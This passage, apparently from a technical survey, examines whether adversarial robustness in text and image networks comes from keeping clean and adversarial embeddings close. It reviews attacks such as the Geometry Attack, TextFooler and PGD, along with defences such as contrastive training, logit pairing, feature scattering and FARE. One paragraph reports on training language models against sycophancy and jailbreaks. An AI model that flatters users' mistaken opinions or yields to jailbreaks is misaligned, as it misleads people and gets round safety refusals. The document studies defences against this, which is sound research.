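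Text length probably explains some of this difference. IMDB reviews are on average more than six times as long as the news items, so an attacker has many more places to look for a harmful word swap. The Geometry Attack may change up to 20 words in either, which is almost half of an average news item but only 7% of an average review, yet it succeeds more often on reviews. Against the undefended models, it replaced an average of 18.6% of the words in news items and 3.5% in reviews, or roughly 8 and 10 words in texts of average length.

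The type of task may also matter. A few words can determine whether a review sounds positive, while a news item usually has many words that indicate its topic. Both datasets with long texts are about sentiment, so these results can't separate the effect of length from that of the task. Meng and colleagues also don't report how far the clean embeddings lie from the decision boundary, which could differ between datasets even when the ratios are the same.

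### Whose adversarial examples?

To measure distances, Meng and colleagues attacked only the undefended model, which had no contrastive stage and was fine-tuned on clean texts. They then ran the same adversarial texts through the other three models. On AG's News, therefore, only the undefended model's distance of 2.4 comes from an attack on the model being measured. The other models' distances of 1.8, 0.7 and 0.7 come from texts designed to fool the undefended model.

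In the paper's transfer experiment on AG's News, texts that the Geometry Attack had made against the undefended model fooled the hard-positive model only 30.2% of the time, while the same attack aimed directly at the hard-positive model succeeded 76.5% of the time. The two rates probably have different denominators, with the transfer rate counting only texts that had already fooled the undefended model. That would explain why BAE-R's transfer rate (26.4%) is higher than its direct success rate against the hard-positive model (14.1%). Even so, about 70% of the Geometry Attack's successful texts did not fool the hard-positive model. If the distance measurements used similar texts, the distance of 1.8 mostly describes attacks that failed against the hard-positive model, and the distance under attacks made directly against it could be considerably larger.

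Some of the drop from 2.4 to 1.8 might have occurred without any defence. An attacker keeps the swaps that work on one particular model. A second undefended model, trained the same way with a different random seed, would probably react less strongly to them, so its average distance would also be below 2.4. Measuring such a model would show how much of the drop is due to contrastive training, but Meng and colleagues don't report this measurement. The drop to 0.7 after adversarial training is probably too large to explain this way.

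Another of their experiments shows that a fixed set of adversarial texts can represent new attacks poorly. They adversarially trained a model on AG's News with one pre-generated adversarial copy of each training text, instead of making new ones for every batch. New Geometry attacks succeeded against this model 55.3% of the time, compared with 20.7% against the model trained on fresh examples.

Meng and colleagues also cite the transfer results as evidence of robustness, because texts made against the hard-positive model fool the undefended model more often than the reverse. For the Geometry Attack on AG's News, the rates are 62.3% and 30.2%. The first rate is higher for all four attacks on all four datasets, but the size of the gap doesn't match the gain in robustness. On IMDB, where hard positives lowered the Geometry Attack's success rate the most, the two transfer rates are nearly equal,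 at 41.4% and 38.2%.

The study also omits two measurements that would have helped test the explanation. It doesn't report distances between clean texts and their hard positives, so we can't tell how much of the contrastive pull remained after fine-tuning or carried over to adversarial examples. It also doesn't report distances for the back-translation models. Attack success rates for these models fall between those for the undefended and hard-positive models, so if closeness explains robustness, their distances should also fall in between.

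### Pulling together or pushing apart

The comparison between the two adversarially trained models is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that robustness comes from pulling clean and adversarial embeddings closer. Adding hard positives left the clean-adversarial distance at 0.7 on AG's News, 0.6 on IMDB and 0.4 on DBpedia, and reduced it only on Yelp, from 0.7 to 0.5. Yet the Geometry Attack's success rate fell on all four datasets. Rounding could hide a decrease of almost 0.1, a sizeable fraction of such short distances, so closeness may still have a small effect.

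The distance between unrelated texts did increase in this comparison, by 0.2 to 0.4 on every dataset (from 4.1 to 4.4 on AG's News, for example). This may have left more room between classes. However, the measure ignores labels, so contrastive training could also raise the average by scattering texts of the same class, which wouldn't help. Larger distances also aren't necessary for robustness. Adversarial training without a contrastive stage reduced them from 3.7 to 3.2 on Yelp and from 3.7 to 3.4 on IMDB while making both models much more robust.

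Meng and colleagues have a better case if the explanation includes both effects. With clean fine-tuning, adding hard positives shortened the distance to adversarial copies and lengthened the distance to unrelated texts on all four datasets. The gap between the two distances also widened in every comparison, including those with adversarial training. The models in each comparison differ only in whether they had a contrastive stage, so it is reasonable to credit that stage with the improved robustness and, apart from the problem of transferred examples, with the changed distances. But it remains unproven that the changed distances caused the improvement.

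A repeat of the study could settle much of this with the same models and datasets:

- Attack each model separately, and record the displacement for failed attacks as well as successful ones.
- Run the undefended model's adversarial texts through a second undefended model with a different random seed.
- Report distances to the hard positives before and after fine-tuning, and include the back-translation and out-of-domain models.
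- Measure each clean embedding's distance to the boundary and how far the attack moves it in that direction.
- Separate unrelated texts of the same class from those of different classes.
- Train each model several times and report full distributions instead of averages.

The boundary measurements matter most. If hard positives work by shortening displacements, the distances from clean embeddings to the boundary should stay roughly the same, while attacks move embeddings a smaller fraction of the way there. If those distances grow and the displacements don't shrink, the gain comes from separation.

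### Later studies of text

Later work has also found that contrastive training on perturbed texts makes language models more robust. Wu and Yeung (2023), in *SCAT*, trained encoders on label-free adversarial texts and then froze them, so that only a small classification head learned from labels. They report better robustness to TextFooler and a similar BERT-based attack, both for BERT and for a network trained from scratch. Freezing the encoder meant that fine-tuning couldn't undo or replace the effect of contrastive training, as it might have in Meng and colleagues' models. *CDAE* (2026) continues this line of work with a contrastive denoising method.

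*RobustSentEmbed* (Asl, Panzade and colleagues, 2024) found larger gains. Its method perturbs a sentence's vectors instead of changing its words, and treats the perturbed version as an additional positive. Averaged over seven tasks, TextFooler's attacks succeeded 37.1% of the time against this method and 72.6% of the time against SimCSE, a contrastive method whose positive pairs are two slightly different encodings of the same sentence.

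Asl and colleagues also measured alignment, which was 0.051 compared with 0.073 for a rival model, and uniformity, which was almost the same for both (−2.295 and −2.305). This fits the closeness explanation better than Meng and colleagues' adversarially trained models do, because the positive pairs moved closer together without the embeddings spreading out more. But these pairs are not clean texts and their adversarial copies, and Asl and colleagues don't report distances for those. Their training also includes a separate task, detecting replaced words, which may contribute to the robustness.

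Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) similarly claim, in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, that a method called PuRe brings perturbed and normal sentences closer together. PuRe uses neither adversarial examples nor a contrastive loss. For each sentence, it removes the direction in which the word vectors are largest overall, then combines the remaining vectors in a new way. On short film reviews, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 6.3% to 30.4%. Their evidence that the sentences move closer is a two-dimensional plot of individual words and a measure of similarity within a sentence, neither of which compares a clean sentence with its adversarial copy.

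Wang and colleagues' ablations suggest that part of PuRe's gain comes from randomness rather than closer embeddings. PuRe uses a randomised calculation to find the direction to remove. When they used the exact calculation instead, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 30.4% to 24.5% on the film reviews and from 17.2% to 3.9% on a paraphrase task, where ordinary fine-tuning gives 2.3%. They suggest that the randomness makes the model less predictable for an attacker. TextFooler compares the model's scores before and after each swap, so random variation in the scores could make it choose the wrong words even if the adversarial embeddings were no closer to the clean ones.

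The best support for closeness in text comes from a method that trains for it and nothing else. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, worked with CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in a shared space. They start from a trained text encoder f₀ and train a new encoder f to minimise

‖f₀(S) − f(S′)‖²

where S is a clean sentence and S′ is a copy with one character changed to make this distance as large as their search can manage. The loss has no labels and no negatives. The fixed target f₀(S) prevents the new encoder from mapping every sentence to the same point.

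On AG's News, accuracy under a one-character attack rose from 44.5% to 63.2%, while clean accuracy fell slightly, from 78.7% to 78.0%. The new encoder had never trained on the news labels. Random character changes gave a little over half of the improvement, and searching for harmful ones gave the rest. So training for closeness can make a text model more robust without explicitly pushing other texts away. This doesn't establish that the same mechanism explains the BERT results, because changing one character is a much smaller attack than replacing 20 words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoided word-level attacks because these often change a sentence's meaning, citing an earlier study in which 56.5% did. When the meaning changes, pulling the two embeddings together would teach the encoder to ignore a real difference.

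*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared training for closeness with training for the right output in large language models. It used pairs of prompts, one clean and one with added text that misleads the model, such as a user's opinion that a wrong answer is correct. One method trains the model's internal activations on the altered prompt to match those on the clean prompt. The other trains the model to answer the altered prompt as it had answered the clean one. Both reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's mistaken opinion, by similar amounts. But in an experiment with Gemma 3 4B, the distance between the activations on the two prompts increased during output training, even though the model became more robust.

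The distance here seems to be the loss from the activation method, which compares the current model's activations on the altered prompt with the original model's activations on the clean one. It would increase if output training changed the activations for both prompts in the same way, even if the two moved closer together. The result therefore may not contradict the idea that robustness requires closeness, though it looks like a direct counterexample. Measuring both prompts in the same version of the model would show whether their activations moved closer together.

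The methods differed much more on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get around a model's refusal. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, jailbreaks succeeded 38.1% of the time after activation training and 5.7% after output training. Combining the two gave 6.6%, so adding the closeness objective to output training brought no further protection. The model also answered fewer harmless requests after output training (75.5%, compared with 88.3% after activation training), so some of output training's advantage may come from a greater tendency to refuse.

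## Whether closeness tracks robustness in image networks

Image networks that resist attacks usually place clean and adversarial embeddings closer together than networks that don't. There are exceptions, and most of the evidence comes from comparing networks that differ in several ways at once.

### Similarity from layer to layer

In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (2022), Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and two small subsets of ImageNet. They attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD and calculated CKA between clean and adversarial embeddings at every layer. In the ordinary networks, CKA stayed high in the early layers and fell to nearly 0 by the last layer. In the adversarially trained networks, it stayed high until about the last ten layers. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy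 was 0% for the ordinary network and 44.2% for the adversarially trained one.

Closeness and robustness increased together, but despite high similarity through most of the network, it misclassified 55.8% of test images under attack. It was 98.2% accurate on its training images under attack. Comparing displacements on training and test images would therefore be a useful test, because robust accuracy differs by 54 points while the weights, architecture and training method stay the same.

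Results for networks of different widths are a counterexample to the general pattern. Cianfarani and colleagues report that clean and adversarial embeddings differed more in wider adversarially trained networks, yet these networks were slightly more robust. Accuracy under attack was 38% for the narrowest network, 41% for one five times as wide and 43% for one ten times as wide.

Ghofrani and colleagues made the same kind of layer-by-layer comparison for ResNet-50 networks trained with contrastive learning without labels, supervised contrastive learning, or ordinary supervised learning. Adversarial training raised CKA between clean and adversarial embeddings in all three. It rose less in the middle layers of the network trained without labels, which was also less robust. With a head trained on clean images, that network was 11.91% accurate on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255, compared with 32.52%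 for the supervised network.

Ghofrani and colleagues suggest that the dip in the middle layers may explain the poor result. To check this, they trained the contrastive network further on clean and adversarial images, this time with labels, and updated the encoder as well as the head. This full adversarial fine-tuning reduced the dip and made the contrastive network the most robust of the three.

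But besides repairing the dip, the fine-tuning gave the encoder labels for the first time and trained it on attacks against the classification loss, which the test attack also targets. The supervised contrastive network had already learned from labels, and full fine-tuning changed its robustness only slightly. Ghofrani and colleagues attribute the improvement to the labels. A dip in the middle layers also can't cause errors by itself if the embeddings are close again by the last layer, since the head receives only the last embedding.

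Another of their results shows that closeness depends heavily on the attack. When they attacked the contrastive encoder by maximising its contrastive loss, accuracy fell only from 70.13% to 65.88%. An attack on the classification loss with the same limit reduced it to 11.91%. The encoder had learned to resist attempts to separate an image from its partner, but an attacker who targeted the label could still find harmful changes. Part of the difference may arise because the contrastive loss applies to the output of a projection network that the classifier doesn't use. The failure isn't inevitable, since RoCL kept 40.27% accuracy under a similar test.

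Ghofrani and colleagues also trained networks against progressively larger perturbations and found that CKA rose, especially near the output. They take this as further evidence that similarity improves robustness. The result shows that stronger adversarial training increases both similarity and robustness, which could happen even if neither caused the other.

### Distances within and between classes

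Bui and colleagues trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training, and attacked them with 250-step PGD. Adversarial training greatly reduced distances both within and between classes, so they prefer the ratio of the two.

That ratio, the relative divergence, followed robustness more closely. It fell during adversarial training as robust accuracy rose, and it was lower in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. It also rose, and accuracy fell, as attacks got stronger.

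The result for attack strength is weak evidence, because a stronger attack on any network moves embeddings farther and causes more errors. The ratio also partly measures the errors it is supposed to explain. When an attack moves a cat image's embedding in among those of dogs, its average distance to other cats rises and its average distance to dogs falls, and both changes raise the ratio.

Bui and colleagues also compared four training methods on ResNet20. These included ADR, an earlier method that makes classes more compact, and their own method, adversarial supervised contrastive learning (ASCL). The "leaked" version of ASCL restricts the contrastive comparisons to images that the network currently gives the same label.

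| Method | Relative divergence | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 78.8% | 48.1% | 36.1% |
| ADR | 0.63 | 76.8% | 51.5% | 38.6% |
| ASCL | 0.49 | 76.4% | 52.7% | 40.9% |
| Leaked ASCL | 0.48 | 75.5% | 53.7% | 42.0% |

A lower ratio goes with higher robust accuracy in every row, but the sizes of the changes don't match. From adversarial training to ADR, the ratio fell by 0.01 and PGD accuracy rose by 3.4 points. From ADR to ASCL, the ratio fell by 0.14 and PGD accuracy rose by only 1.2 points. With only four networks, other measures can easily produce the same order. Clean accuracy, for example, falls as robust accuracy rises, but doing worse on clean images is not a plausible explanation for robustness.

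ASCL adds two terms to the loss for adversarial training. The contrastive term pulls together clean and adversarial images of the same class and pushes other classes away. The consistency term penalises differences between the predicted probabilities for an image and its adversarial copy, much as TRADES does. Bui and colleagues also trained ResNet20 with different weights on these terms:

| Contrastive weight | Consistency weight | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
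|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 78.8% | 36.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 80.1% | 34.7% |
| 0 | 2 | 75.4% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 2 (ASCL) | 76.4% | 40.9% |
| 0 | 4 | 71.2% | 43.1% |

ASCL's contrastive term made the network less robust when used alone. The consistency term alone accounts for 3.9 points of ASCL's 4.8-point gain, and it acts on predictions rather than embeddings. AutoAttack ran on only 1,000 images, so the remaining 0.9 points could be noise.

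The contrastive term did better in larger networks. Adding it to adversarial training alone raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.81% to 50.31% in ResNet18 and from 51.12% to 52.80% in a wide ResNet, although accuracy under PGD fell by about a point in the wide ResNet. Bui and colleagues give the relative divergence only for ASCL as a whole, so it is unclear whether the term that lowered this ratio is also the one that made ResNet20 more robust.

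### More robust networks with wider clouds

Random noise inside a network can improve robustness without keeping the perturbed copies of an image close together. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) compared an ordinary ResNet-50, an adversarially trained one, and VOneResNet50, whose first layers imitate the primate visual cortex and add noise. The noise makes VOneResNet50 embed the same image slightly differently each time.

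They made 50 perturbed copies of each of 100 ImageNet images, using one-step attacks from random starting points. At each layer, they measured the width of each image's cloud of embeddings, which depends on the cloud's radius and on how many dimensions it extends in. The width stayed roughly constant from layer to layer in the adversarially trained network, as expected if closeness explains robustness. The clouds grew wider in both VOneResNet50 and the ordinary network, even though VOneResNet50 is more robust to small perturbations.

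Dapello and colleagues attribute this to overlap between clean and adversarial embeddings. Noise spreads the embeddings of one clean image over a cloud, and a weak attack leaves the embedding inside that cloud. To test for overlap, they trained linear classifiers to distinguish the noisy embeddings of a clean image from those of its adversarial copies. The weaker the attack, the more often the classifiers failed. The network's head is trained to give the clean cloud one label, so it will probably give the same label to an adversarial embedding inside the cloud.

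The clouds in the width comparison came from perturbations of up to 8/255, while the accuracy comparison went only up to 1/255. VOneResNet50 may well fail at the larger limit, and if it does, we should expect wide clouds there. However, noise widens the clouds at any attack strength.

Their speech network is a better comparison because it can use the same weights with and without noise. They trained it with noise to recognise 793 words. With the noise switched off at test time, it was still more robust than a network trained without noise, and its clouds resembled those of an adversarially trained network. Switching the noise on made it even more robust, but the clouds for different recordings became much harder to separate. The attack averaged gradients over eight noise samples per step, which makes it less likely that this extra robustness came only from noisy gradients weakening the attack.

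A supporter of the closeness explanation could measure displacement relative to the spread that noise causes. On that measure, weak attacks do leave embeddings close to the clean ones. But under this version of the explanation, a network could become more robust by spreading out its clean embeddings, even if the attack moves them just as far. More noise increases the overlap between clean and adversarial embeddings, but it also mixes the classes, and in the speech network an intermediate amount gave the best accuracy under attack.

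### Similarity between different networks

"Similar representations in robust networks" can also mean that different networks have similar embeddings. *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) found that networks with different architectures became more similar to one another as their robustness increased. The comparison used images altered to contain only the features that a given network uses. Ghofrani and colleagues cite this work as showing that clean and adversarial embeddings become similar, but its main result is about similarity between networks. Two networks could arrange images in the same way even if an attack moves the embeddings far in both.

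*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the test with CKA and three other similarity measures. On the full ImageNet, similarity between networks again increased with robustness. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one of the four measures correlated significantly with robustness for unaltered images.

They also found that more robust networks agreed less often on the labels of clean images, even on the full ImageNet dataset, where their embeddings were more alike. To find out why, they replaced the heads of the most robust networks with new linear ones trained on the same embeddings. The new heads agreed more often than the original ones, although they were less accurate, so much of the disagreement must have come from the heads. Three of the four similarity measures were even higher for images on which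 the networks disagreed than for those on which they agreed.

This shows that embeddings in trained networks, rather than constructed examples, can look very similar on standard measures and still receive different labels. It doesn't test whether clean and adversarial embeddings are close within a network.

### A reversal on MNIST

Ismalej and colleagues reported that ranking defences by accuracy can give the opposite order to ranking them by closeness. They trained 48 small fully connected networks on 1,000 images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained three without a defence and each of the other 45 against one of three attacks at one of five perturbation budgets, with three networks for each combination.

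All three attacks take a single step along the gradient g of the loss, but they scale it differently:

- FGSM, as before, uses only the signs of the gradient and adds ε · sign(g).
- The ℓ2 attack adds ε · g/‖g‖₂, which fixes the Euclidean length of the whole change.
- The ℓ∞ attack adds ε · g/‖g‖∞, which moves the pixel with the largest gradient by ε and all others in proportion to their gradients.

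At the top budget, the ℓ∞-trained networks lost 17.3 points of accuracy under their own attack, compared with 32.6 for the FGSM-trained networks and 39.8 for the ℓ2-trained networks under theirs. ℓ∞ training was the best defence by this measure, but its networks had the largest normalised displacement of the three (0.233) and the lowest neighbour recovery (0.30 out of a maximum of 1).

Ismalej and colleagues attribute the conflict to attacks of unequal strength. At the top budget, ε is 32/255 for both FGSM and the ℓ∞ attack, but the average Euclidean length of the change is 2.63 for FGSM and 0.64 for the ℓ∞ attack. The ℓ∞-trained networks therefore faced a much easier test, but the geometric figures are averages over all three attacks. On the ℓ∞ attack alone, these networks had a displacement of 0.133 and neighbour recovery of about 0.60.

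Most of the reversal disappears when all the networks face the same attack. The table shows accuracy at the largest budget, averaged over three networks.

| Trained against | FGSM | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.8% | 9.2% | 51.4% |
| FGSM | 53.3% | 38.9% | 75.6% |
| ℓ2 attack | 48.5% | 49.9% | 75.8% |
| ℓ∞ attack | 19.2% | 24.8% | 74.1% |

The ℓ∞-trained networks were the least accurate defended networks in every column, including the one for their own attack, where the difference was small. This also held at the two budgets below this one. Under FGSM, displacement was 0.206 for the FGSM-trained networks, 0.300 for the ℓ∞-trained ones and 0.414 for the undefended ones, and networks with shorter displacements were more accurate. The defended networks had a smaller average displacement than the undefended ones in all 45 combinations of training attack, test attack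 and budget. The study supports a correlation between closeness and robustness.

However, the reduction in accuracy loss is far from proportional to the reduction in displacement. Under FGSM attacks, ℓ∞ training reduced displacement about 55% as much as FGSM training did, but reduced accuracy loss only about 25% as much. This isn't surprising, since accuracy also depends on the distance to the decision boundary.

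Closeness and robustness also disagree somewhat under a common attack when closeness is measured in the raw embeddings. The displacements above come from the three-dimensional M-PHATE map, whose distances are hard to interpret. Under the ℓ2 attack at the top budget, MMD² in the map, which compares the whole clean and adversarial sets, is 0.014 for the ℓ∞-trained networks and 0.008 for the FGSM-trained ones. This fits their accuracies of 24.8% and 38.9%. In the raw 64-dimensional embeddings, MMD² is 0.0065 and 0.0089 respectively, so the two sets appear closer in the less accurate networks. Projecting the embeddings can therefore change which defence looks better by MMD², although this doesn't establish a similar reversal in displacement.

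The experiment used so few training images that clean accuracy was only about 90%. Single-step attacks are weak, and a network trained against one can learn to make it fail while remaining vulnerable to attacks with more steps. Ismalej and colleagues ran no multi-step attacks, so both the accuracies and the displacements may make the networks look more robust than they are.

### Causes that change together

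A failed attack can by itself create a correlation between closeness and robustness, because researchers usually calculate displacement and robust accuracy from the same adversarial examples. If a network makes the gradient useless to the attacker, the attack may barely move the embedding, and the predicted label will stay correct. The network then appears robust and its clean and adversarial embeddings appear close, although a better attack would produce a large displacement and an error. Measuring displacement with one attack and accuracy with a stronger one would reduce this problem.

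A harder problem is that training methods change displacements and boundary distances at the same time. In this invented example, an attack moves an image's embedding straight towards the nearest boundary:

| Network | Distance to boundary | Displacement | Label under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2 | 3 | wrong |
| Defended | 4 | 1 | correct |
| Only the displacement changed | 2 | 1 | correct |
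| Only the boundary distance changed | 4 | 3 | correct |

In a study that compares only the undefended and defended networks, the robust network will have both the shorter displacement and the larger boundary distance, so the comparison can't show which change was needed. Here either change alone would have been enough. Adding more networks trained by the same two methods would strengthen the correlation without separating the causes.

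Recent methods still combine alignment with class separation. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness through Multi-Objective Representation Learning* (Hotegni and Peitz, 2024) adds two terms to an existing defence such as TRADES. One makes clean and adversarial embeddings point in similar directions, and the other uses labels to gather each class and push different classes apart. Adding both to TRADES raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.94% to 50.64% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 26.21% to 25.91% on CIFAR-100. Even a large gain from adding both terms would not show which one produced it.

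Correlations are more useful for testing strong claims. If robustness always required shorter displacements, a more robust network's embeddings would never move farther than a less robust network's under the same attack. A single well-measured exception would refute that claim, whatever else differed between the two networks. Showing that shorter displacements cause robustness requires a network like the third one in the table, whose displacement changes while its boundary distance stays fixed. Ordinary training methods rarely produce such a network.

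## Experiments that change closeness or robustness directly

An experimenter can try to separate the effect of shorter displacements from that of larger boundary distances by changing one quantity on purpose. There are three ways to do this:

- Force clean and adversarial embeddings together, and see whether the network becomes more robust.
- Make the network more robust by a method that has no term for distance, and see whether the embeddings move closer.
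- Train by a method that normally does both, but block the embeddings from moving closer, and see whether the gain in robustness disappears.

Adding a training penalty that pulls clean and adversarial embeddings together tests whether closeness is enough to make a network robust. If robustness improves, closeness may not be the cause, because the penalty may also move clean embeddings away from the decision boundary. To test whether closeness is necessary, researchers can make a network robust by other means and check whether its clean and adversarial embeddings end up close.

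Blocking clean and adversarial embeddings from moving closer together would be the most informative test, but it is hard to do well. If a penalty only held the average distance at its old value, the network could satisfy it by lengthening displacements in directions that the head ignores. The penalty would have to fix the part of the displacement that changes the scores, measured relative to the head's weights. Any remaining robustness gain would then have to come from larger boundary distances. No study discussed here has done this.

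### Logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, forced clean and adversarial outputs together by adding a penalty to the adversarial training loss J:

J + λ · (1/m) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′)‖²

Here f gives the logits, xᵢ′ is the adversarial copy of image xᵢ, m is the number of images in the batch and λ sets the strength of the pull. The penalty is a good test of closeness because it acts on logits. With a linear head, the change in the logits depends only on the part of the displacement that the head uses, so the network can't reduce the penalty by shrinking the displacement in other directions. If the penalty reached zero for every allowed change to the images, no allowed attack could change a predicted label.

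On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under attack with the penalty, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without it. The attacks were targeted, meaning that each was designed to produce one particular wrong label. They could change each colour value by up to 16/255 and took at most ten steps.

*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) tested a network that Kannan and colleagues had released against an attack of up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen label for 98.6% of images. Kannan and colleagues replied that their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released. The test therefore shows that the released network is not robust, but it only casts doubt on the original accuracy of 27.9%.

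Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test images and found that the surface was sometimes bumpier than in an ordinary network. Attacks needed more steps to increase the loss, but they still succeeded.

The pairing penalty can itself encourage such bumps, because training computes it only on the adversarial images its own attack finds. Training can lower the penalty by making all allowed changes harmless, or by making the harmful ones hard to find. In the second case, a weak attack finds only images with short displacements and correct labels, so the distance and robustness both look good until someone runs a longer attack.

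In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own networks, which allows a more controlled comparison. In one version, the networks were trained to classify only clean images, so only the pairing penalty pushed them towards robustness. Another version used clean logit pairing, which pulls together the logits of two random clean images, usually from different classes. Kannan and colleagues had been surprised to find that this also seemed to make networks robust.

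Each cell in the table gives accuracy under a standard PGD attack, then under the strongest one that Mosbach and colleagues ran. The strongest attacks used a larger step size, 200 to 400 steps, and 100 to 10,000 random starting points.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.9% → 0.4% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% → 4.1% | 2.8% → 0.0% | 12.2% → 0.7% |
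| Adversarial logit pairing alone | 96.0% → 88.9% | 23.6% → 10.7% | 17.2% → 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% → 88.0% | 16.0% → 6.7% | 25.5% → 16.3% |
| Adversarial training with pairing | 96.6% → 85.7% | 19.0% → 6.4% | 25.4% → 16.5% |

(The CIFAR-10 figures are low because the limit was 16/255, twice the usual one.)

Clean logit pairing provided almost no real protection. Its 62.4% accuracy under attack on MNIST was measured using an attack with badly chosen settings. Adversarial logit pairing was enough to match or beat adversarial training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, although Mosbach and colleagues warn that an even stronger attack might remove some of this gain. On Tiny ImageNet, it provided almost no protection.

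The penalty made little difference to adversarial training when every training image was adversarial. It helped more when half of the images were clean, raising accuracy under the strongest attack from 7.3% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.4% to 13.5% on Tiny ImageNet. Forcing clean and adversarial embeddings closer together can therefore produce robustness, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the dataset and on what else the network is learning.

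### Feature scattering

In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, Zhang and Wang (2019) trained a network to classify perturbed images correctly. They made these images without using labels, by moving each batch as far as they could from the clean batch, as measured by the network's outputs. The loss has no term that pulls the two batches together, so any closeness would be a by-product.

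The attack maximises the optimal transport distance between the two batches:

min over T of Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ c(i, j)

Here c(i, j) is the cosine distance between clean image i and perturbed image j, and Tᵢⱼ is the share of image i matched to image j. The formula uses the matching with the smallest total weighted distance, so it compares whole sets of images, as MMD does.

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and Wang reported 70.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 44.9% for ordinary adversarial training. With 100 steps, accuracy was 68.6% when the attack used the usual loss but 60.6% when it used the difference between logits, which suggests that the 20-step result may overstate the model's robustness.

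Croce and Hein found that AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 36.64%, below the 44.04% of an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues. Their improved PGD left accuracy at 64.42% with the usual loss, and at 37.29% with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits and targets particular wrong classes. Nearly all of the apparent advantage therefore came from testing with attacks that used an unsuitable loss.

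Feature scattering still gives some protection, since ordinary networks score 0% even under PGD. But the re-test undermines Zhang and Wang's explanation for its success. They credited the matching across images because pairing each image only with its own copy lowered accuracy from 60.6% to 50.6% under their strongest attack. This 10-point difference is less than half of the 24 points that AutoAttack removed, so it could easily reflect how well each network resisted a particular attack.

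### Stronger pulls in image networks

Penalizing the distance between clean and adversarial embeddings can also work against classification. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, trained networks to classify clean and adversarial images while a third loss term pulled their embeddings together. For more than 40% of the network's parameters, the gradients of the classification and closeness terms conflicted, so a step that reduced one loss tended to increase the other.

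Waseda and colleagues attribute the conflict to moving the clean embedding towards the adversarial one, which spreads the attack's damage to clean images. Moving the adversarial embedding towards the clean one repairs that damage instead. The gradients conflicted strongly when they trained by moving only the clean embeddings, and conflicted less when they moved only the adversarial ones. Yu and colleagues make much the same argument about identity confusion in contrastive training, where the embedding of a clean cat image follows that of its adversarial copy towards the embeddings of trucks.

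Waseda and colleagues' remedy treats the clean embedding as a fixed target, so that only the adversarial one moves. This weakens the closeness penalty, and the two embeddings end up farther apart. If closeness drove robustness, accuracy under attack should fall. They tested the change in eight settings (two datasets, two architectures, and batch normalisation either shared or separate for clean and adversarial images). Accuracy under AutoAttack rose in five and fell in three, with an average change of 0.1 points. Clean accuracy rose in seven of the eight, by up to 5.2 points.

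Separate batch normalisation mattered more. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack in every comparison, by between 1.5 and 6.1 points.

The next table compares six ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, ordered by the cosine similarity between their clean and adversarial embeddings. MART is a variant of TRADES, and LBGAT trains the network to match the clean predictions of a separate, ordinary network.

| Training | Cosine similarity | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
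|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way pull | 0.9985 | 82.93% | 46.50% |
| TRADES | 0.9693 | 81.25% | 48.54% |
| One-way pull, full method | 0.9450 | 87.82% | 49.02% |
| Adversarial training | 0.9423 | 83.77% | 42.42% |
| MART | 0.9390 | 82.15% | 47.83% |
| LBGAT | 0.9236 | 85.00% | 48.85% |

The two-way pull left clean and adversarial embeddings about 3 degrees apart, compared with about 19 degrees for the one-way method, but the one-way network was more robust. Across all six networks, the rank correlation between similarity and robust accuracy is −0.2, but six networks are too few for this to be evidence of a relationship in either direction.

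A very high cosine similarity between clean and adversarial embeddings may also mean that the network has squeezed all of its embeddings into a narrow cone. Consistent with this, Waseda and colleagues' plot of clean images shows less separation between classes after the two-way pull. Dividing the angle between a clean image and its adversarial version by the typical angle between unrelated images would show how close the pair is relative to the overall spread of embeddings.

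A ResNet-18 trained with the two-way pull was 4 points more robust than one trained with plain adversarial training, but a wide ResNet trained with the pull was less robust, at 41.17% compared with 46.26%. The two-way networks also learned from clean images, which plain adversarial training doesn't use, so neither difference is due to the pull alone.

### Training CLIP for closeness alone

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) comes much closer to changing only the displacement. CLIP classifies a photograph by choosing the caption, such as "A photo of a cat", whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's embedding. The captions act as a classification head and stay fixed while the image encoder trains.

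Their method, FARE, starts with CLIP's original image encoder φ₀ and trains a new encoder φ to minimise

max over allowed z of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

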